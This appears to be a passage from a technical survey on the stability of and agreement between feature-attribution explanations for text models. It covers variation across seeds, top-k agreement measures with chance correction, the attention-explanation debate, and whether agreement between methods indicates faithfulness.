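Correlations with the mean are also higher than correlations between individual models. If every pair of models has correlation $r$, a model's correlation with the mean of many others is roughly $\sqrt r$. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues compared individual explanations with each other and found correlations of 0.13 to 0.15 for one short text and 0.38 to 0.42 for another. A value of 0.15 on their measure corresponds to about 0.39 on the newer one.

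### What makes explanations similar across seeds

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fine-tuned and frozen versions of CamemBERT. Training adjusted all the weights in the fine-tuned version, but only the classification layers in the frozen version, leaving the pretrained encoder unchanged. For a 51-word text, they kept only the seven highest scores in each explanation. Across 100 seeds, these scores fell on only 10 different words for the frozen models, close to the minimum of seven, and on most of the words in the text for the fine-tuned models. The noise measure would not show this pattern because it averages over words, so the researchers recommend adding box plots of each word's scores.

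The frozen models share one encoder, however, so their explanations may partly reflect what that encoder emphasises on any task. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares the top 25% of tokens from two models using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. It first compares two models trained from different seeds, then a trained model with a copy whose classification layers were reset to random weights. The figures are averages over four encoders and four datasets.

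| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vanilla gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The vanilla gradient scored 68%, compared with about 14% for random scores, but destroying the classification layers changed the top tokens no more than retraining did. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished retraining from destroying the layers.

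Stability also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) built ten-word sentences whose class depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James". Explanations were almost identical across 100 models. When random words replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation with the mean for that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can only score words that are present, so no word in those sentences could correctly explain the class. The models' explanations still agreed fairly well, partly because they all tended to give higher scores to words near the start and end.

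Training hundreds of models is expensive, but adding random noise to one model's weights is a poor substitute. Caraker and colleagues tried adding noise to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and measured its attention scores. With added noise, 88% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, compared with 14.5% across five models that they fine-tuned.

### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

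In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP explanations are more stable when they score whole sentences instead of tokens. They compared pairs of models that differed only in their initial weights and made nearly the same predictions. The Jaccard similarity between the two models' explanations was higher for sentences than for tokens in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews and medical abstracts, the median advantage for sentences was 5 to 22 percentage points. On Wikipedia articles, tokens did better with all four models, by 4 to 25 points.

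For BERT on film reviews, the two models had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of cases and never had exactly the same top tokens. This comparison favours sentences because they are more likely to match by chance. In a four-sentence review, the top 25% is a single sentence, and two random rankings would pick the same one a quarter of the time. An exact match between two random sets of 50 tokens is practically impossible.

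Repeated SHAP runs on a single model gave a clearer result. Sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 67 points. This is probably because SHAP could use just over 2,000 samples, while a ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences. When Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues instead summed token scores within each sentence, the sentence scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did.

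They also asked people to label texts with and without highlights. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. The difference between sentences and words was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so greater stability did not clearly make the explanations more useful.

### Decoding settings in generated text

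Settings such as temperature affect how a generative model picks each token from its computed probabilities, but they do not change the model. If the analyst holds the response fixed and explains its original log probability, a deterministic attribution method gives the same scores at every temperature. The scores differ when the model generates a different response. The analyst should therefore generate several responses at each setting, compare the scores of the prompt tokens, and report separately how much the responses differed.

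In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested HETA, a method that combines attention, second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. They used three seeds and 54 combinations of temperature, repetition penalty and two limits on which tokens the model may pick. On Llama-3.1-70B, three quality metrics changed by at most 0.6% to 0.8% for HETA and by 2.1% to 3.4% for nine other methods.

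These figures describe the metrics, not the token scores. For example, one metric is the attribution on a science passage that contains the answer, minus the attribution on an unrelated story. This metric would stay the same if two important words in the science passage swapped scores.

The percentages also depend on the starting values. On the paper's benchmarks, the Soft-NC faithfulness score for this model was 0.13 for integrated gradients and between 3.7 and 9.9 for HETA, so a 2.7% change in the first is smaller in absolute terms than a 0.6% change in the second. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the outputs of AI agents back to earlier turns, reports run-to-run variation in points instead. The standard deviation was at most 1.1 points for a method that samples at random, and never large enough to change the ranking of methods.

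### Explaining one trained model or the task

How much variation across seeds matters depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If a filter removes someone's post, that person wants to know about that filter, because the other models the developer might have trained had no part in the decision. A faithful explanation of the filter may well differ from explanations of those models. Integrated gradients gives identical scores for any two models that compute the same function, so the 56% overlap found by Zafar, Donini and colleagues suggests that the models differed, even though they mostly predicted the same labels.

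Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues object that explaining a single model may be arbitrary when nothing made it preferable to others trained with different seeds. They imagine an automated court judgment for which equally accurate models would give the person on trial very different reasons. The explanation of the model in use could still be accurate, but a random seed would have arbitrarily determined the grounds for the judgment, and the person would have good reason to want to know that.

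A researcher who wants to learn how opinion pieces differ from news needs many models. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues looked for words that ranked among the top 100 in at least five of ten models. From these words they derived nine new features, such as the share of quoting verbs, for a simple linear classifier. With these features, its accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, which is evidence that the recurring words reflected the task and not just one model. Müller and colleagues caution that there are so many workable solutions that even many models are unlikely to reveal them all.

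Averaging over models can also produce an explanation that fits none of them. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and half the models rely only on the first word while the other half rely only on the second. The mean explanation gives the two words equal scores, although no model uses both. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that when features carry the same information, no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature without ties. Averaging over enough models gives a tie, which describes the task fairly but misdescribes the model someone is using.

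## Measuring agreement between two attribution methods

An analyst can measure agreement between two attribution methods by applying both to the same model, text and output, then comparing the results. Retraining the model or rerunning LIME instead shows how much one method's scores vary. Many studies compare methods using six measures that Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* after asking practitioners what they count as disagreement.

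### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They described four kinds of disagreement:

| Two explanations disagree if they differ in | Share of interviewees |
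|---|---:|
| The set of top features, usually the top five to ten | 84% |
| The signs of the top features | 76% |
| The order of the top features | 72% |
| The relative order of particular features of interest | 64% |

One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. But 24 of the 25 interviewees said that raw values from different methods are not comparable, because LIME scores are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP scores are Shapley values. So none of the six measures uses the size of the scores directly.

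### The six measures

Four of the measures compare top-k sets, chosen by magnitude. Feature agreement is another name for top-k overlap, the number of shared tokens divided by $k$. The other three also divide by $k$ but add a condition for counting a shared token. Rank agreement requires the token to have the same rank under both methods, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both.

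In the worked sentence with $k = 3$, G and P share "superb" and "dragged". Both methods rank "superb" first with a positive score and "dragged" second with a negative one, so all four measures equal 2/3. With $k = 2$, they all equal 1. The measures differ at $k = 4$, where "acting" becomes a shared token but ranks third in G and fourth in P. Feature and sign agreement are then 3/4, while rank and signed rank agreement are 1/2.

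Rank agreement is strict. Suppose a third method ranked "but" first, followed by "superb", "dragged" and "acting". It would share three of its top four words with G, but its rank agreement with G would be 0, because it ranks each shared word one place lower than G does.

The last two measures apply to any set of features the analyst chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient for that set. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in the set that both methods put in the same order. Without ties, it equals $(1 + \tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. Pairwise rank agreement is 24/28, or 0.857, for all eight words. For "acting" and "but" alone it is 0, since G ranks "acting" higher and P ranks "but" higher.

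Choosing features of interest makes sense for loans, where every applicant has a salary and a credit score. But different texts contain different words, so in their text experiment Krishna and colleagues used all the words.

### Agreement expected by chance

Suppose someone shuffles P's scores among the $N$ tokens. Each of G's top $k$ tokens then has a probability of $k/N$ of landing in P's top $k$, so the two sets share $k^2/N$ tokens on average. Dividing by $k$ gives the chance level of feature agreement:

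$$\mathbb{E}[\text{feature agreement}] = \frac{k}{N}$$

For rank agreement, the token that G ranks in a given place has a $1/N$ probability of having the same place in the shuffled P. The top $k$ places therefore have $k/N$ matches on average, and dividing by $k$ gives a chance level of $1/N$ for any $k$. The chance level is 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement and 0 for rank correlation.

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper concerns models of DNA, for which researchers report how well attributions overlap with known binding sites. Across 268 proteins, the highest chance level was 3.6 times the lowest. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the chance level and rescaling:

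$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A value of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. For G and P at $k = 3$, the chance level of feature agreement is 3/8, or 0.375, and the corrected value is 0.47. With $r$ shared tokens, the same correction can be written as

$$\frac{rN - k^2}{k(N-k)}$$

This is Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes as one of the two most widely accepted measures for comparing sets of selected features.

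The next table shows how the choice of $k$ affects the result for the worked sentence.

| k | Feature agreement | Chance level | Corrected | Rank agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.875 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.25 |

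Feature agreement and its chance level both reach 1 at the full length. At $k = 7$, feature agreement looks high but is slightly below chance. Corrected agreement is unreliable this close to the full length, since at $k = 7$ it can only be −0.14 or 1. Rank agreement falls steadily because the two methods agree on no rank after the second.

The formula $k/N$ assumes that an uninformative method is equally likely to pick any token. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) found that this kind of assumption fails for heart scans, where random maps that pass through the usual processing steps do not score at the theoretical level. Summing scores over word pieces causes a similar problem in text, because it favours words with many pieces under both methods, even when the piece scores are random. Shuffling the piece scores before summing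 them, and repeating the calculation many times, gives a more realistic chance level.

### The news classifier experiment

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to an LSTM that classified texts from the AG News dataset into four topics. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, vanilla gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on 7,600 texts, with $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for vanilla gradients and gradient × input.

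Müller and colleagues report that AG News texts average 43 words, so the chance levels are about 0.25 for feature agreement and 0.02 for rank agreement. The two gradient methods shared 6.7 of their top 11 words on average, compared with about 2.8 expected by chance, and their corrected agreement is 0.48. A rank agreement of 0.09 means that one word in 11 has the same rank in both methods. This is low but about four times the chance level, and it does not show that the methods highlight different words.

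These corrections are approximate because the chance level differs from text to text. With $k = 11$, the chance level is 0.50 for a 22-word text and 0.125 for an 88-word text, and the average of the two is 0.31. Dividing 11 by the average length of 55 words gives only 0.20. It is therefore better to correct each text's score before averaging.

Chance also affects some comparisons between datasets. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, methods scored higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. With $k = 5$, those two have the highest chance levels, 0.71 and 0.50. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows. Some of that trend would appear even with random scores, since both $k/N$ at a fixed $k$ and $1/N$ fall as $N$ rises.

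Rank correlation avoids this problem. On the news texts, it was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, but only 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. Sampling noise may explain part of KernelSHAP's low correlations. The researchers used 500 samples per text after finding that more samples barely changed the scores. But Yang and colleagues found in repeated runs that KernelSHAP's rankings can be unstable even when its values barely change, and that instability would lower its correlation with any other method.

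In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. For each pair of methods, they picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Participants still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. They often chose between methods based on a method's theory or publication date (33%) or their own intuition about the case (32%). Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, half used personal rules such as picking a favourite method, and only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

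### News summaries and the effect of shorter inputs

Aswani and Shetty (2024) used four of the six measures in *Explainable News Summarization*. They explained BART's summaries of 500 XSum articles and PEGASUS's summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The attribution methods were attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP, which combines SHAP with integrated gradients. They merged token scores into sentence scores, so $k$ counts sentences.

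Attention and DeepLIFT had a feature agreement of 0.75 on XSum and 0.60 on CNN/Daily Mail at $k = 11$. Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower figure to CNN/Daily Mail's longer and more complex articles. But the agreement expected by chance is also lower for longer articles. The chance estimates in the table assume 25 words per sentence.

| | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average words per article | 431 | 760 |
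| Estimated sentences | 17 | 30 |
| Feature agreement at k = 11 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Estimated chance level | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Estimated corrected agreement | 0.29 | 0.37 |

After correction, agreement on the top sentences is no longer higher on XSum. The full rankings did agree better there, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.38. Attention and LIME had a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 on XSum, close to the chance level of 0.5, and a Spearman correlation of only 0.1.

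To reduce disagreement, Aswani and Shetty grouped each article's sentences into segments by meaning, then summarised and explained each segment separately. On CNN/Daily Mail, this raised the feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP at $k = 4$ from 0.33 to 0.67. They conclude that segmentation helps, but the increase could be entirely due to chance agreement being higher in shorter texts. Under the same assumption about sentence length, chance agreement is 0.13 for a whole article, 0.40 for a segment of ten sentences and 0.67 for a segment of six. If the segments had six sentences, the observed agreement would be no better than chance, whereas if they had ten, agreement corrected for chance would have risen from 0.23 to 0.45.

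The measures based on full rankings did not improve. On XSum, the Spearman correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Segmentation also changes what the methods explain, because each segment gets its own summary. Better agreement on how to explain those summaries would not resolve the disagreement about the summary of the full article.

### Results on newer models

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, studied a classifier with about 400 million parameters that assigned medical abstracts to five categories without training on that task. They compared the top 20 tokens of SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and an attention-gradient method. They used Jaccard similarity $J$, which is lower than feature agreement whenever the sets overlap only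 partly. For sets of equal size,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The average Jaccard similarity was 0.27, equivalent to a feature agreement of about 0.43. However, the sets seem to have had fewer than 20 tokens, because one pair has a reported similarity of 0.500, which two sets of 20 cannot produce. They would give 0.481 with 13 shared tokens and 0.538 with 14. The chance level cannot be calculated without the exact set sizes and the lengths of the abstracts.

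The paper concludes that agreement between the methods rises with the model's accuracy. The vaguest category, general pathological conditions, had both the lowest accuracy (6%) and the lowest similarity (0.17). But the comparison used only one correctly classified abstract per category, so the low similarity may come from that particular abstract. The digestive abstract also had a slightly higher similarity than the cardiovascular one, although the model was less accurate on digestive diseases.

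Tied scores complicated these measures in an earlier study. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 film-review sentences and score each word's importance. They compared its scores with those from LIME and occlusion and found high disagreement between every pair of methods, although no method was clearly more faithful than the others.

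ChatGPT gave many words the same score. Sentences had 18.2 words on average, but only 2.7 different scores when the model explained before predicting. In one nine-token sentence, "entertainment" and "education" scored 0.75, "Offers" and "rare" scored 0.5, and everything else scored 0. The third word in the top-3 set is therefore an arbitrary choice between "Offers" and "rare", and beyond $k = 4$ the remaining words come from those that scored 0. Breaking such ties at random lowers agreement even if the methods don't really disagree.

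With large language models, artifacts of a single method can also cause disagreement. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline concentrates the scores on the earliest tokens of a prompt. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which arise because the path from the baseline passes through inputs unlike real text. A method without such a path may well rank the tokens differently. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) reports an oscillating pattern for Llama-3.2-1B that appeared with integrated gradients but not with SmoothGrad.

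Perfect agreement is also not a realistic target when the methods are noisy. *XU-RS* (2026), which computes attributions for a Llama model, requires repeated runs of the same method to share at least 75% of their top 20 tokens on average. Two different methods with a feature agreement of 0.75 would meet that standard.

Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out other causes of a disagreement before reporting it. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output at the same granularity, then compares their baselines and their rules for handling missing features. Finally, the analyst estimates each method's sampling error by comparing its results with those from a run that uses more samples. Vanilla gradients and KernelSHAP fail the second check because they measure different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. The same applies to any comparison of a gradient method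 with a perturbation method, including G and P.

### Rank-biased overlap, Jensen-Shannon divergence and distances

Feature agreement ignores order within the top-k set, so it can hide disagreement about the most important features. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from a credit-risk model on tabular data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP. Rank agreement takes order into account, but it counts a shift of one place the same as a shift of ten.

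Rank-biased overlap falls between the two. It averages the overlap at every depth and gives the most weight to the top of the list. For full rankings of $N$ tokens, one version is

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{N} w^{d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{N} w^{d-1}}$$

Here $A_d$ is feature agreement at $k = d$, and $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline. The analyst has to choose $w$ instead of $k$. For G and P, rank-biased overlap is 0.90 with $w = 0.8$ and 0.94 with $w = 0.5$. Rank-biased overlap also needs a correction for chance, because shuffled scores would give 0.42 with $w = 0.8$ and 0.25 with $w = 0.5$.

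Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the tokens' shares of the total magnitude. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of shares and $H$ is entropy, it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares on entirely different tokens. For G and P it is 0.10. Squaring the scores in G would raise it to 0.32 without changing any ranks, so the divergence depends partly on how concentrated each method's scores are. *Ranking to Learn* (2017) describes a variant for comparing rankings, where 0 means random rankings and 1 means stable ones. The variant works for top-k lists as well as full rankings.

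Another option is to select the top tokens until they hold a fixed share of the total attribution, as *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* does for words. A threshold of 70% selects two words in G and three in P, so the Jaccard similarity of the two sets cannot exceed 2/3, even if both methods rank every word identically.

The choice of measure can change which methods look alike. When Müller and colleagues ranked ten pairs of methods by similarity for each of 20 news classifiers, top-k measures and Euclidean distance gave markedly different rankings. Rankings based on Euclidean distance were more consistent across the classifiers, with an average tau of 0.77 compared with 0.67 for feature agreement. Both averages include only statistically significant correlations, so they probably overstate the consistency. Scale may explain some of the higher consistency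 of Euclidean distance, because two methods that produce very small scores will be close together on every classifier, whichever words they rank highest.

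## Whether agreement is evidence that an explanation is right

Measures of agreement show only how similar two sets of scores are. But since 2019, researchers have also used them to judge quality, treating correlation with the scores of established methods as evidence in a method's favour. This practice began with a dispute about attention weights.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained BiLSTMs with an attention layer for text classification, question answering and natural language inference, and calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the scores from gradients and leave-one-out. Depending on the dataset and class, the average tau was 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.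 Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than with attention, by 0.2 or more on average.

Noise among unimportant words lowers tau, but Jain and Wallace doubted that it explained their results, because it should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. They also pointed out that attention agreed much better with gradients (0.48 to 0.84) in a simpler model that encodes each word separately.

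The second point is weaker than it looks. They held the attention weights $\alpha_t$ fixed while computing gradients. If $h_t$ is the simple model's representation of word $t$, and $\theta$ holds the weights of its output layer, then

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t}\right| = \hat y(1-\hat y)\,\alpha_t \left|\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

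Each gradient score contains the word's attention weight as a factor, so some correlation between the two is built in, even for words that hardly matter. In a BiLSTM, a word also affects the representations of its neighbours, so its attention weight is no longer a factor of the whole gradient score.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, they could move attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the output.

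Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, criticized this second experiment. They argued that a model learns its attention component together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights for each text does not show that any trained model would produce them. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

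They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original attention evidently gave more weight to useful words.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not dispute them. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that Neely and colleagues later challenged that part of the argument.

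### Five attribution methods on two models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether established methods would pass the agreement test that attention had failed. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with one another and with attention, using DistilBERT and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout instead of raw attention weights. They trained each model with three different seeds and explained 500 test examples from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs.

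Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so Neely and colleagues left these two pairs out of their averages. The table gives the average tau over the five datasets.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
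| All eight pairs not built on one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention and each of the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the BiLSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods than they did with one another, as Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, hardly any methods agreed except the related pairs, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which had a tau of 0.39 to 0.55 depending on the dataset. Attention rollout agreed slightly better with the five methods (0.17) than the unrelated methods among them agreed with one another (0.11). Anyone who rejected attention on the BiLSTM for its low agreement would, by the same reasoning, have to prefer it on DistilBERT.

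Agreement also depended on the task. On the BiLSTM, average agreement among all the methods, including attention, was 0.42 for film reviews and 0.23 for sentence pairs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on short film reviews with the BiLSTM but only 0.05 with DistilBERT, so two methods that agree on one model may not agree on another.

### Arguments against using agreement as a test

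Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading methods by agreement, mainly because nobody has shown any of these methods to be a reliable standard. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and had said that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

Low agreement does imply something if there is a single correct ranking. The share of token pairs that two rankings order differently is $(1-\tau)/2$, and this share obeys the triangle inequality, like a distance. If methods A and B have correlations $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ with the correct ranking, and $\tau_{AB}$ with each other, then

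$$\tau_A + \tau_B \le 1 + \tau_{AB}$$

With $\tau_{AB} = 0.11$, the two methods cannot both have a correlation above 0.56 with the correct ranking, so at least one is inaccurate. If one matched that ranking perfectly, the other's correlation with it would be 0.11. High agreement alone does not show that either method is accurate, because two identical rankings can both be completely wrong.

Neely and colleagues doubt that a single correct ranking exists. A ranking compresses a long calculation into an ordered list, and several lists may be equally faithful. If a model detects a contradiction between a word in the first sentence and one in the second, it makes little sense to ask which word matters more. Two methods that rank different words first would disagree without either being wrong. The arbitrary order of unimportant words adds to the disagreement, and Neely and colleagues write in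 their 2022 paper that comparing only the top tokens is not an easy solution.

It is harder to say what should replace agreement. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests that measure faithfulness directly. The 2022 paper also recommends checking whether explanations match human intuition, which tests plausibility instead.

Direct tests of faithfulness have a related problem. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* argues that a deletion test is an attribution method too, since deleting one token and recording the drop is just leave-one-out. To demonstrate this, the paper compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and made each of them win by changing how the test altered the text:

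| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words with likely alternatives | Test pads out unimportant words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg, which replaces words with likely alternatives | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE, which pads out the other words | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Higher is better within each column, and each method scored best on the test that most resembled its own calculation. *ICE* (2026) reports that faithfulness results for seven newer language models also depended on how the test altered the input, in all six languages studied. Still, such tests measure how the model responds to a change, which a comparison of two sets of scores does not.

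### Agreement between methods that err independently

Kamp and colleagues make the opposite case. In science, a finding is more likely to be correct if researchers reach it by different means. Kamp and colleagues argue that if two attribution methods work differently but give similar results, they are probably similarly faithful or unfaithful. They also argue that when one method disagrees with the majority, the majority is more likely to be right.

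A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose two methods each put the correct word first with probability $q$ in a sentence of $n$ words. When they are wrong, they pick one of the other words at random, independently of each other. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2/(n-1)}$$

For $q = 0.5$ and eight words, agreement raises the probability that the explanation is right from 0.5 to 0.875, because independent methods rarely make the same mistake.

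Now suppose that the second method effectively repeats the first one's calculation half the time. The probability falls to 0.58, so agreement is hardly better evidence than one method alone. Agreement also adds little if the methods err on different occasions but tend to make the same mistake. If both always choose the first word when they are wrong, the probability is 0.5, and their agreement adds no evidence.

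Kamp and colleagues warn that some methods correlate by design. Sarpong and Commey list several such relationships. DeepLIFT, with one of its standard rules, approaches integrated gradients when the steps between baseline and input are small. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient × input on networks that use $\max(0, x)$ units and have no constant terms. A vote among methods would count near-duplicates like these as separate pieces of evidence.

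Methods with different formulas can also share an error. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), perturbation methods rely on inputs unlike the training data, while gradient methods describe only tiny changes, which may not match the larger changes people have in mind. In the experiments by Kamp and colleagues, the two methods that agreed most were LIME and Partition SHAP. Both mask tokens, so if the classifier responds strangely to masked text, both will probably give misleading explanations. Agreement between a gradient method and a perturbation method, such as G and P on "superb", is better evidence because their main weaknesses differ.

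Kamp and colleagues use the majority argument to speculate that gradient × input and integrated gradients (without multiplying by the input) were the least faithful of their six methods. Both did badly in the comparison with shuffled scores and often selected punctuation, which supports the suspicion. But no method fell below its shuffled copy under the recommended threshold, so the poor agreement came partly from the choice of threshold.

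### Methods that answer different questions

Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values measure different things, so they can disagree even when every calculation is exact. The differences can be large when the model's output levels off.

Take an invented sentiment score for a review with the words "superb", "brilliant", "funny" and "acting":

$$f = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2) + \min(0.3,\ 0.6x_3) + 0.2x_4$$

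Each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first term works like a logical OR, since either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to bring it to its maximum of 1. With all four words present, the vanilla gradient, leave-one-out and the Shapley value give, in that order:

| Word | Slope at the input | Drop after removal | Average over all orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| superb | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
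| brilliant | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| funny | 0 | **0.3** | 0.3 |
| acting | **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every column is correct, but each ranks a different word first. A small change to "superb" has no effect because the first term is already well past its maximum. Removing "superb" has no effect either, because "brilliant" is still there. But "superb" adds 1 if it is added before "brilliant" and 0 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both with an all-zero baseline, also give the values in the last column.

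LIME could give either of the last two columns, depending on how it weights the copies. Its scores approach the drops after removal if it gives nearly all the weight to copies with one word missing, and match the averages if it weights all 16 subsets equally. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement within a single method, using satellite radar images of floods, and stresses that the choice of baseline can strongly affect an explanation.

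Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have.

This may help explain why agreement was higher on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT. If a model just added up the contributions of its words, removing a word would have the same effect whatever the other words were, and leave-one-out and Shapley values would be identical. A BiLSTM that classifies short film reviews may be closer to such a model than a transformer is. If so, high agreement would reflect the simplicity of the model's calculation as well as the quality of the methods.

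But not every disagreement can be explained by the methods answering different questions. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet their average tau on DistilBERT was 0.09. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable. If both methods defined a missing token in the same way, the inequality above also implies that at least one of them approximated the Shapley values poorly, since its correlation with the true ranking was at most about 0.55.

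### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the methods. They trained neural networks to reduce two errors at once:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{consensus}}$$

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second penalises low Pearson and Spearman correlation between vanilla gradients and integrated gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement. The experiments used small networks and three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, so the results may not carry over to text.

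On housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two gradient methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was part of the training objective, also rose, from 56% to 79%. Chance level is 50%, so these two had barely agreed on the order of features before. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, by less than two percentage points in one example on electricity data, but stayed above a linear model's.

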